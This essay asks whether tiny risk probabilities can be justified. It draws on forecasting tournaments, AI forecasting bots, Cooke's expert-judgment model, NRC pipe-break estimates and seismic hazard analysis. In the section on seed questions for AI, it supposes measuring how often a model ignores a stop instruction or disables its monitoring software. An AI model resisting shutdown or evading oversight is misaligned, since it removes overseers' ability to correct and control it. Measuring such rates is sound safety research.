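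The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view. The next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

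### Faster than almost anyone expected

Recent forecasts of AI progress have also missed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

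The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

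Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Many forecasters who explained their answers on that test hadn't extended the existing trend. Forecasts seem to be less accurate when they look further ahead or concern a breakthrough, and a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 does both.

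If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, that is some reason to think they also underestimated the risk of AI catastrophe. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The median of 78 superforecasters for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The conditional question asked about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is rough. Someone who shared the superforecasters' views in 2022 but now expects AGI well before 2070 should, by the superforecasters' reasoning, give a figure closer to 1%.

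That is about a fourfold rise, though, and it leaves most of the disagreement in place. In the later study of 22 people, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups agreed that very capable AI was likely but disagreed about what it would do by 2100. A higher AI score on a mathematics test does little to settle whether people will keep control of such systems. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider group of bad outcomes that includes extinction, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

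AI can also improve substantially before it has large effects. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. Forecasts of catastrophe are also about AI's effects rather than its test scores, so this slightly favours the sceptics. It is only weak evidence, because the economy may change slowly until the systems become dangerous.

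The misses matter more as evidence of how reliable the forecasters are on AI. Someone who gave 2.3% to an event that happened within three years has good reason to suspect their picture of AI is missing something. The error could be in either direction, but a very low estimate has far more room to rise than to fall. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance her picture is badly wrong, and that in that case the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4%. Her overall estimate rises from 0.1% to about 0.29%, even though she allowed for errors in both directions.

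### Machines that forecast

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving them summaries of recent news. The best model's Brier score of 0.135 was better than the 0.149 that a human crowd had scored on a different set of questions, but worse than the score of a group of expert forecasters. The questions came up an average of 38 days before the answer was known, so they tested only short-range forecasting.

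In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale, against 36 for top professionals, and expected parity in about six months. If the institute is right, parity too came sooner than forecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an earlier survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

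Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, disputes that AI has caught up. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that the superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench are two years old and that today's models answer completely different questions. That's a serious weakness, because different questions add noise to the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. It concedes that the sample is small, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters had won all of the site's quarterly contests against AI. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters, which should make the comparison fairer.

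Matching superforecasters on such questions wouldn't make AI systems reliable on rare events, for the same reasons that accuracy on those questions doesn't make superforecasters reliable on rare events. But an AI system could take the large tests that small probabilities require, because it can answer 3,000 questions about unlikely events in an afternoon, which no human team will do. People would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

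Many builders stop their bots from giving very small probabilities. Lu notes that early language models often did worse than someone who answers 50% every time, because they were overconfident and favoured very high and very low numbers. Newer bots make this mistake less often, but they sometimes confuse units or mistake an open question for a settled one, and then give a nearly certain answer that is wrong. In a Metaculus bot tournament in autumn 2025, 47% of the builders in the top 15 set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, compared with 29% of those in the bottom half of the prize winners.

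Limiting how low a bot's forecasts can go may improve its log score. Suppose a bot's forecast is one in a thousand and its builder raises it to 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the limit adds about 0.009 to the penalty. If it does happen, the limit cuts the penalty by 2.3. The limit therefore improves the average score if events that the bot would put at one in a thousand happen more often than about once in 255 times. That is about four times the rate the bot forecast, and misreading three questions in a thousand would be enough to reach it.

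Forecaster G, who knew every true probability but never went below 1%, lost a little accuracy through this caution. The same caution can help a forecaster who makes occasional mistakes. But a bot that never goes below 1% can't help a government choose between Ruth and Omar, because it would answer 1% whichever of them was right.

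## Does structured expert judgment reach one in a thousand?

A forecasting tournament can pick its best people from thousands of volunteers over several years. A government that wants to know how fast an ice sheet will melt, or how often a reactor pipe will break, may have ten specialists and a few months, and structured expert judgment suits that situation. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a version in 1988 that tests the experts before anyone relies on them, and analysts have since used it in more than a hundred panels. Writing for Resources, Cooke contrasts this with tournaments, which ask for the probabilities of newsworthy events. His method mostly asks about uncertain quantities and tests experts on questions from their own field. If any established procedure can show that Ruth's one in a thousand is reliable, it is probably this one.

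### From seed questions to a pooled answer

In Cooke's method, called the classical model, the target questions are the ones the government cares about. Usually nobody can check the answers to those in time, so the experts also answer seed questions, typically about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Good seeds come from unpublished data or from reports due in a few months. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. Specialists do no better on those than other people, and their results on them don't predict how well they do in their own field.

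For every question, each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions.

The simplest check is to count how many true values fall outside an expert's 90% intervals. On ten seed questions, an expert whose probabilities are all correct would have one such miss on average and a 7% chance of three or more, so three misses give a p-value of 0.07. The p-value drops to 0.01 for four misses and 0.002 for five.

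The full calibration score, which Colson and Cooke call statistical accuracy, uses all four bins. If there are *N* seeds, *s*ₖ is the share of true values in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should be there, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

*T* is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. It is again a p-value, so 1 is the best score and values near 0 are bad. Unlike the simple count, *C* depends on where the misses fall. For example, an expert might have three misses in ten, with four of the other true values just below the median and three just above. The score is about 0.31 if two of the misses are too high and one is too low, but 0.06 if all three are too high.

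Experts could protect their calibration score by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If bin *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that range, the expert's information on the question is

*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

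An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score *C* times their information score *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the highest *C* × *I*. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several factors of ten, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

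Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a study of damage from invasive species that ships brought into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions. The best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was between one and two billionths. The expert with the worst calibration score also had the highest information score, because their intervals were very narrow, but those intervals kept missing the true values. Two experts received all the weight, split 65% and 35%. Their pool had a calibration score of 0.93. A pool that weighted all nine experts equally scored 0.04, and its intervals were a third wider on average.

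### How well experts do

Colson and Cooke collected 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects from airport safety to volcanoes. Of 320 experts, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. All 320 had passed a selection process and were answering questions about their own subject. In a review of six other panels, experts' rankings of each other correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance on the questions.

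Luck can't explain most of the differences in calibration between experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on 49 studies with 530 experts. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any consistent differences in skill. If the original differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

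So it makes sense to give better experts more weight, and in 31 of the 33 applications the weighted pool had a higher combined score than the equal-weight pool. But that comparison used the same seed questions used to set the weights, which biases the result in the weighted pool's favor. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become available. They did for two of the 45 studies in an older collection and for none of the 33 applications.

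Researchers split the seeds instead. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and scored the pools on the rest. They averaged over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten seeds. The weighted pool scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later got 42 out of 49. An early check by Robert Clemen had found only 9 out of 14, which could easily be chance, but the newer results are hard to dismiss.

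But the weighted pools won because they were more informative. On the held-back seed questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, while the equal-weight pools averaged 0.54 and a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The weighted pools' information score was about twice as high, which corresponds to intervals roughly half as wide. Giving up some calibration for narrower intervals is probably a good trade for a fisheries manager, but it is less attractive for someone worried about rare disasters, who would rather have slightly wider intervals than miss an extreme outcome.

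The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to leave out three of those questions. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to one depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

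### Which seeds, and how many they are worth

That instability lends some support to the old complaint that the answer depends on which seeds the analyst chooses. Critics also object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, so experts may score better by misreporting their beliefs. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, mentions both objections and adds a third.

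A dishonest expert could get a perfect calibration score without revealing anything about the answers. Suppose there are 20 seed questions and the expert is sure that every answer lies between 0 and 1,000. On nine of them, the expert gives a 5% quantile of 0 and a median of 1,000, which puts the answer in the second bin. On another nine, the expert gives a median of 0 and a 95% quantile of 1,000, which puts the answer in the third bin. On one of the remaining two, all three quantiles are above 1,000, and on the other, all three are below 0. The bins then fill in exactly the right proportions, so the calibration score is 1.

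Any analyst who talked with this expert would notice, so this is a minor threat in practice. Colson and Cooke also point out that the full weighting scheme rewards honesty in the long run, over a large set of questions, but 10 or 20 questions are too few to count as a large set.

Calleo's own objection is that the p-value treats the seeds as independent. If ten seeds cover this year's number of terrorist attacks in ten regions, a worldwide surge will make all ten answers higher than anyone expected, and a perfectly calibrated expert will get a terrible score for one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. That figure comes from 100 strongly dependent seeds, far more than most panels use. With ten seeds, the rate never went above about 14%.

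Real panels seem to have this problem. Calleo examined three studies in which experts estimated the same kinds of quantity for several regions and periods. The studies covered political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth. Their 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the seeds depended on each other, the equivalent number ranged from 8 to 15.

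Dependence accounts for some of the experts' poor record, but probably not most of it. Across 45 older studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. If the seed questions in each study were equivalent to only half as many independent questions, 53% still would. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001. Correcting for dependence raised their scores 10 to 100 times, but only one came close to 0.05.

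Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

### Nothing lands in the tail

Fifteen independent seed questions are enough to expose an expert whose 90% intervals are far too narrow, but far too few to check a one-in-a-thousand tail. If an expert's 99.9% quantiles are right, the expected number of true values above them is 0.01 with ten questions and 0.02 with 20. If the expert is wrong by a factor of ten, so that each true value has a 1% chance of exceeding the quantile, there is still a 90% chance that none of ten values does and an 82% chance that none of 20 does. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues examined had 580 seed questions between them. Even if one expert had answered all of them with correct 99.9% quantiles, the expected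 number of true values above those quantiles would be less than one.

The standard format doesn't ask for a 99.9% quantile, so the analyst has to fill in the distribution above the 95% quantile, usually by spreading the last 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the range. Suppose the experts' answers about the cost of an accident run from £0 to £100 million. The 10% extension takes the top of the range to £110 million. An expert with a 95% quantile of £90 million then gets a 99.9% quantile of £109.6 million and a probability of zero for anything above £110 million. Both results come from the 10% rule, not from the expert, and they would have been different if a colleague had given an answer above £100 million.

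The information score wouldn't help much even if the format included a 99.9% quantile. Colson and Cooke describe it as insensitive to a distribution's tails. A bin with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.001 × ln(0.001 / *r*), so making that bin a thousand times narrower changes its contribution by 0.007. By comparison, the experts in the Great Lakes study had information scores between 0.4 and 2.3. This insensitivity is useful for stopping a few extreme guesses from dominating the score, but it also means that two experts can disagree enormously about the worst outcomes and receive almost the same weight.

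### Twelve engineers and a broken pipe

One way around the missing quantile is to ask experts to estimate the frequency of the rare event itself. An expert can then say that a certain pipe most likely breaks once in a million years, with a 5% quantile of once in a hundred million years and a 95% quantile of once in 50,000 years. This produces very small frequencies without requiring anyone to name a 99.9% quantile.

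The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used this approach for loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor leaks water faster than its normal supply can replace it. US rules require emergency cooling systems to handle a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe. Engineers widely regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to know how unlikely before it revised the rules. It couldn't work this out from records because only the smallest breaks had ever happened. In 2008, the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* reported the judgments of 12 specialists, each with at least 25 years' experience.

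The NRC thought people judge ratios better than absolute numbers, so it asked the panel to compare failures with precisely defined base cases. A few members first estimated how often breaks would occur in the base cases, using operating records or computer models of how cracks grow. Each panellist then chose suitable base cases as anchors and judged how many times more or less likely other failures were, giving a middle value and 5% and 95% bounds. The panellists worked out their answers at their own institutions, went through them in day-long individual interviews, and could revise them after seeing the group's results.

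The panel had no seed questions to set the weights, but it practised on general-knowledge questions about older American men, a type that Colson and Cooke advise against using for scoring. The panellists' 90% intervals contained the truth 82% of the time for the number of such men, 61% for their rates of various illnesses, and 71% to 72% for ratios of those rates between age groups. These results mildly support asking about ratios. The NRC also took them as a warning and widened the intervals of the panellists who had given the narrowest ones.

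The table gives the results for pressurised-water reactors, the type on which the panel disagreed most. The frequencies are per reactor per year. The last column is the highest panellist's median divided by the lowest panellist's.

| Size of break | Group median | Group mean | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over ½ inch | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 | 8 |
| Over 1⅝ inches | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1,600 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
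| Over 3 inches | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Over 7 inches | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Over 14 inches | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 5 million | about 100,000 |
| Over 31 inches | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million | about 10 million |

The panellists' estimates differed by a factor of only eight for the smallest breaks, most of which are ruptures of the thin tubes in steam generators and have happened often enough to count. For the next size up, which had never occurred, their estimates differed by a factor of more than a thousand. That gap is as wide as the one between Ruth and Omar, even though the engineers had the same data and had spent months on the same questions. They also largely agreed about why pipes break, naming the same kinds of corrosion and fatigue and the same welds, but this didn't lead them to similar numbers.

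Two panellists account for much of the factor of ten million for the largest break. One panellist's 95% quantile was lower than everyone else's 5% quantile. Without that panellist the factor drops to 4,000, and without the panellist at the other extreme it drops to about 100. The gaps for medium-sized breaks are harder to attribute to outliers, because those answers were spread fairly evenly across the range.

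The NRC could check the panel's estimates against experience only for the smallest breaks. For boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean estimate was 6.5 per 10,000 reactor-years and the recorded rate was 5.5. For pressurised-water reactors, the panel's mean was twice the recorded rate, mostly because the panel expected a newly discovered form of corrosion to cause more failures. These results are only partly reassuring, because the panellists had seen the record and many had used it as their anchor, so agreement with it doesn't show that they could have estimated the rate without it.

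When experts disagree this much, the result depends heavily on how the analyst combines their estimates. The NRC's main results use the geometric mean, which is close to the panel's middle opinion. Cooke's model averages the distributions themselves, so the highest estimates count for much more. If Ruth and Omar had equal weights, the chance of AI catastrophe would be about one in 2,000 under Cooke's model and one in 32,000 under the geometric mean. The £7 billion precaution breaks even at one in ten thousand, so the government would buy it if it used Cooke's model and refuse it if it used the geometric mean. The NRC found that averaging distributions gave significantly higher means and 95% quantiles than its own method did, and it declined to recommend a single set of frequencies for every purpose.

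### What would the seeds be for AI?

Applying Cooke's model to AI catastrophe would require seed questions that resemble the target question, and readers would have to believe that they do. Colson and Cooke say that people will reject the weights given to experts if they don't see performance on the seed questions as a sign of ability on the target question.

Some seeds would be easy to write, such as how the next model from a given company will score on a test that isn't yet public, how many serious AI incidents companies will report in the next six months, or how much computing power the year's largest training run will use. The answers would arrive quickly, and the experts couldn't look them up. But most of these quantities depend on how fast AI improves, so one surprise could push all of them in the same direction. If every pair had a correlation of at least 0.5, Calleo's formula implies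 that even a thousand such seeds would be worth no more than about seven independent ones.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to this design, since its short-range questions could serve as seeds. But accuracy on those questions barely correlated with views on long-run risk, so weighting participants by their scores would have barely changed the group's estimate and would not have distinguished Ruth's supporters from Omar's.

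Seeds drawn from tests of AI systems are more promising, because AI systems, unlike reactors, can easily be tested over and over. A laboratory can run a model 100,000 times and count how often it ignores an instruction to stop or tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Experts could give quantiles for that rate before seeing the result. The true rate might be one in 500 or one in 50,000, and the laboratory would know it to within a reasonable margin. Twenty such seeds, covering different models and kinds of misbehaviour, would show whether anyone can estimate rare frequencies in AI. Nobody would have to wait for a result to land in the tail, because each seed would itself be a rare frequency that somebody had already measured.

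Skill at predicting those rates might still not extend to catastrophe. Colson and Cooke think the ideal target for expert judgment is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which nobody will measure directly but which scientists have measured in other animals. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behavior. Whether a misbehaving model kills most of humanity depends on who has deployed it, what systems it can access, and how quickly companies and governments react.

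A panel could use ratios as the NRC did, taking a measured rate of misbehaviour as the base case and asking how much rarer a catastrophe would be. The NRC's engineers only had to extend their judgments from half-inch breaks to slightly larger ones in the same kind of pipework, and even then their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. An AI panel would have to extend its judgments much further, from a failed laboratory test to the deaths of billions of people.

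## How do seismologists justify one in ten thousand a year?

Engineers who design nuclear power stations want to know how hard the ground at a site will shake about once in ten thousand years. Nobody has monitored any site for that long, but seismologists still give the engineers annual exceedance frequencies of one in ten thousand and lower. An annual exceedance frequency is the average number of times per year that shaking at a site exceeds a given level.

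Seismologists calculate that number from quantities that are easier to measure, using expert judgment to fill the gaps, rather than asking a panel for it directly. The method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, comes from a 1968 paper by the engineer Allin Cornell. Mulargia, Stark and Geller quote that paper at length in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (2017), although they want to abolish the method. Before Cornell, seismologists often gave engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. Cornell thought such figures were ill-defined, and that seismologists probably made them more cautious for more important buildings, hiding a decision about safety inside a scientific estimate. He wanted seismologists to supply a curve showing how often each level of shaking occurs, so that engineers, who knew the costs, could choose a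 point on it.

### From small earthquakes to rare shaking

Suppose a power station stands near one fault zone, which produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more every ten years on average. Earthquakes of that size are common enough to count. The Gutenberg-Richter law extends the count to larger ones:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*.

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* depends on how active the region is, and most studies put *b* at about 1. Each extra point of magnitude then makes earthquakes ten times rarer, so the zone produces magnitude 6 or more once a century and magnitude 7 or more once in a thousand years. We assume it can't produce magnitude 8.

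A ground-motion model then estimates how strongly each earthquake would shake the station, as a multiple of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance can shake the station very differently, so the model gives a typical value and a scatter around it. In this example, about two thirds of earthquakes produce shaking within a factor of 1.8 of the typical value.

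| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Typical shaking at the station | Chance of exceeding 1 *g* | Frequency of exceeding 1 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 0.08 *g* | 0.0013% | 1 in 870,000 a year |
| 6 to 7 | 0.009 | 0.2 *g* | 0.37% | 1 in 30,000 a year |
| 7 to 8 | 0.0009 | 0.4 *g* | 6.3% | 1 in 17,500 a year |

The last column adds up to about one in 11,000 a year. A full analysis does the same sum for every source near the site and lets magnitude and distance vary continuously:

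λ(*x*) = Σ ν ∫∫ P(*X* > *x* | *m*, *r*) *f*(*m*) *h*(*r*) d*m* d*r*.

Here λ(*x*) is the annual frequency of shaking above *x*, and the sum runs over the sources. Each source produces ν earthquakes a year, with magnitudes *m* distributed as *f* and distances *r* distributed as *h*. The probability inside the integral comes from the ground-motion model.

This calculation doesn't require a record of 1 *g* at the station, but the result depends heavily on the assumed scatter. Even the largest earthquakes in the table typically produce only 0.4 *g*, so 1 *g* requires an earthquake that shakes the station unusually hard. If two thirds of earthquakes fell within a factor of 1.65 of the typical value instead of 1.8, the calculated frequency would drop to one in 28,000 a year.

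Engineers often express these frequencies as return periods. A return period of 2,475 years is an average, and doesn't mean that strong shaking arrives on schedule. The odd number comes from maps of the shaking that each site has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years. If exceedances are independent and equally likely every year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the return period. With *p* at 0.02 and *t* at 50, *T* is −50 / ln(0.98), or 2,475 years. The other common choice, a 10% chance in 50 years, gives 475 years. Shaking with a frequency of one in ten thousand a year has a 0.5% chance of occurring in 50 years.

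### A million versions of one calculation

Seismologists disagree about nearly every input. *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) describes the analysis for the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, which allowed five speeds for the movement of the most important fault, from 0.6 to 3.1 millimetres a year. The typical shaking from a magnitude 7 earthquake five kilometres away ranged from 0.27 to 0.50 *g*, depending on the ground-motion model.

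Analysts handle such disagreements with a logic tree. Each disputed input is a fork, each option is a branch with a weight, and every path through the tree gives a complete curve of shaking against frequency. Some trees have more than a million paths. In the worked example, changing the typical shaking for the largest earthquakes from 0.4 to 0.27 *g* would lower the total frequency to one in 21,000 a year, and changing it to 0.50 *g* would raise the frequency to one in 6,900. If both branches had equal weight, the mean frequency would be about one in 10,400 a year.

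The logic tree separates aleatory uncertainty, which is the random scatter within each branch, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread between branches. Analysts therefore have to write down how much their own ignorance could change the answer.

The spread is often large. For Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for nuclear waste in Nevada, estimates of the shaking with a frequency of one in ten thousand a year ranged from 0.2 *g* at the 5% quantile to 0.9 *g* at the 95% quantile. The mean of all the curves usually lies above the median, because a few branches with very high hazard raise it. Official maps usually show the mean, so sites that experts know less about tend to get a higher hazard.

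### How a panel fills in the tree

Somebody has to choose the branches and their weights, and two large studies that did this in the 1980s for nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States got significantly different results. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for expert panels in 1997. Operators of American reactors used this procedure when the NRC told them to reassess their earthquake hazard after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The current version is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018.

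The process has four levels, each costing more and involving more people than the last. In a Level 3 study, a small team evaluates all the relevant data and models and then builds the logic tree. Resource experts present data to the team without taking sides, while proponent experts argue for particular models and defend them against questions. An independent panel follows the work from start to finish. It judges whether the team considered everything relevant and gave adequate reasons for its choices, not whether the panel agrees with the team's model. In Level 4, several experts or teams make separate assessments, and a facilitator makes sure they challenge one another.

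A Level 3 study has three main workshops. The first covers the available data and the issues that matter most for the hazard. At the second, proponents of rival models debate them in front of the team. At the third, the team presents a preliminary model and the reviewers challenge it. Team members may have published their own models, but they have to judge those as critically as anyone else's. The guidelines recommend hiding the actual strength of shaking in early results, for example by dividing every value by that of a reference case, so that nobody gets attached to a particular answer.

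The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. The team must leave out any model it finds indefensible instead of giving it a token weight to look inclusive.

Unlike Cooke's model, SSHAC doesn't score the experts. One reason is that they are supposed to change their minds, whereas classical elicitation, according to the NRC, assumes that they arrive with their answers ready. A score from before the first workshop would be a poor guide to what an expert thinks after the third. SSHAC also has a different purpose, which is to give a regulator confidence that the study has fairly covered what informed specialists could defend. No quantitative test can prove that it has, and the NRC remarks that the study would be unnecessary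 if such a test existed.

This should make the answer depend less on which experts a company happens to hire. The answer could still be wrong, because nobody at the workshops would challenge an assumption that the whole field shares. The NRC also warns that the distributions may be too narrow, partly because people underestimate their own ignorance and partly because published models may not cover all the possibilities. A SSHAC study therefore still needs a check from outside the process.

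### Many places instead of many years

Seismologists can check the maps against the shaking that people have experienced. *California Historical Intensity Mapping Project (CHIMP)* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2020) compiles 46,502 observations from 62 California earthquakes between 1857 and 2019. Most are online reports from recent decades, and the rest come from sources such as newspapers, government postcards and interviews with witnesses. The researchers expressed each observation as an intensity, a number that describes the effects of shaking on people, objects and buildings. When two researchers independently rated the same historical report, their ratings were within one unit of each other 94% of the time.

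In 162 years, a site has only about a 6% chance of exceeding its 2,475-year shaking, so one site's record can't show much. Under the rule of three, showing that a level of shaking is exceeded at a rate no higher than one in ten thousand a year would require about 30,000 years without an exceedance at one site. Salditch and colleagues therefore used many sites. If the map is right, about 6% of all sites should have exceeded their 2,475-year shaking, and about 29% their 475-year shaking.

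The actual shares were 0.6% and 6.4%. Of 2,687 sites, 17 had exceeded the 2,475-year level, when the map implied about 170.

The 2,687 sites amount to far fewer independent tests, though, because one large earthquake shakes hundreds of them. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) simulated shaking histories from the same assumptions as a hazard map. On average the histories matched the map, but individual ones varied widely, so California's 162 years may have been quiet by chance.

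Other countries show the same pattern, which makes bad luck a weaker explanation. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compared hazard maps with historical records in five countries. The table gives the share of sites where shaking exceeded the level mapped using mean hazard.

| Place | Years of records | Return period in years | Expected share | Observed share |
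|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 66% | 34% |
| California | 162 | 2,475 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Japan | 510 | 2,475 | 19% | 12.5% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33% | 3% |

If the maps were correct, each country would be about equally likely to come out above or below its expected share, so the chance of all five coming out below would be about one in 32. Different groups had built the maps and collected the records, and the countries have different kinds of faults, so the researchers looked for something common to all the comparisons.

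In California, they ruled out several explanations as the main cause. Allowing for soft ground made the gap slightly larger. Using the median hazard instead of the mean closed about a tenth of it. The maps include earthquakes down to magnitude 5, many of which are missing from the historical record. Gallahue, Salditch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Minimum Magnitude on California Seismic Hazard Models*, found that excluding earthquakes below magnitude 6 from the maps closed 10% to 20% of the gap, and that raising the cut-off to 6.6 closed 30% to 35%.

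The largest part of the gap came from the equations that convert the maps' acceleration or velocity values into intensity, the measure used in the historical records. These equations work well for the typical shaking in an earthquake, but they overstate the intensity of unusually strong shaking, which contributes most to the maps. Correcting them reduced the gap in California by 40% to 70%. Salditch and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic problem with the maps themselves.

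That conclusion seems a little too reassuring. If the correction applies to California's 475-year map, it has the same effect as raising the observed share from 6% to between 15% and 22%, which is still below 29%. The researchers expect a similar improvement in other countries but haven't shown it. A test in Italy also avoided the conversion problem by using instruments. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* reports that 143 stations with about 50 years of records had fewer exceedances than three hazard models predicted at the shortest return period, although problems with the sample may have contributed. The models passed at longer return periods, but that test was weak because, even if every station had run throughout, the expected number of exceedances of 2,475-year shaking would have been only about three.

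Still, the remaining error is small compared with the gap between Ruth's and Omar's estimates for AI, which differ by a factor of a thousand. After the correction, the expected share for California's 475-year map is 1.3 to 1.9 times the observed share. Even without the correction, the gap for 2,475-year shaking is a factor of ten.

### Rocks that haven't fallen over

We can't learn much from historical records about shaking that occurs once in ten thousand years. If California's maps were right about that level of shaking, about 43 of the 2,687 sites should have had stronger shaking since 1857, but a single large earthquake could account for all of them. Seismologists have turned for longer records to boulders that balance on narrow bases and would fall over in strong shaking. A boulder that is still standing puts a limit on how hard the ground has shaken since it became precarious.

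Rood and colleagues studied seven such rocks on the Californian coast near Diablo Canyon, where the ground and the distance from the main fault are similar to Diablo Canyon's. They measured each rock's shape and calculated its chance of toppling at each level of shaking, using a model that other researchers had tested on shaking tables. The most fragile rock would have an even chance of toppling at 0.45 *g*.

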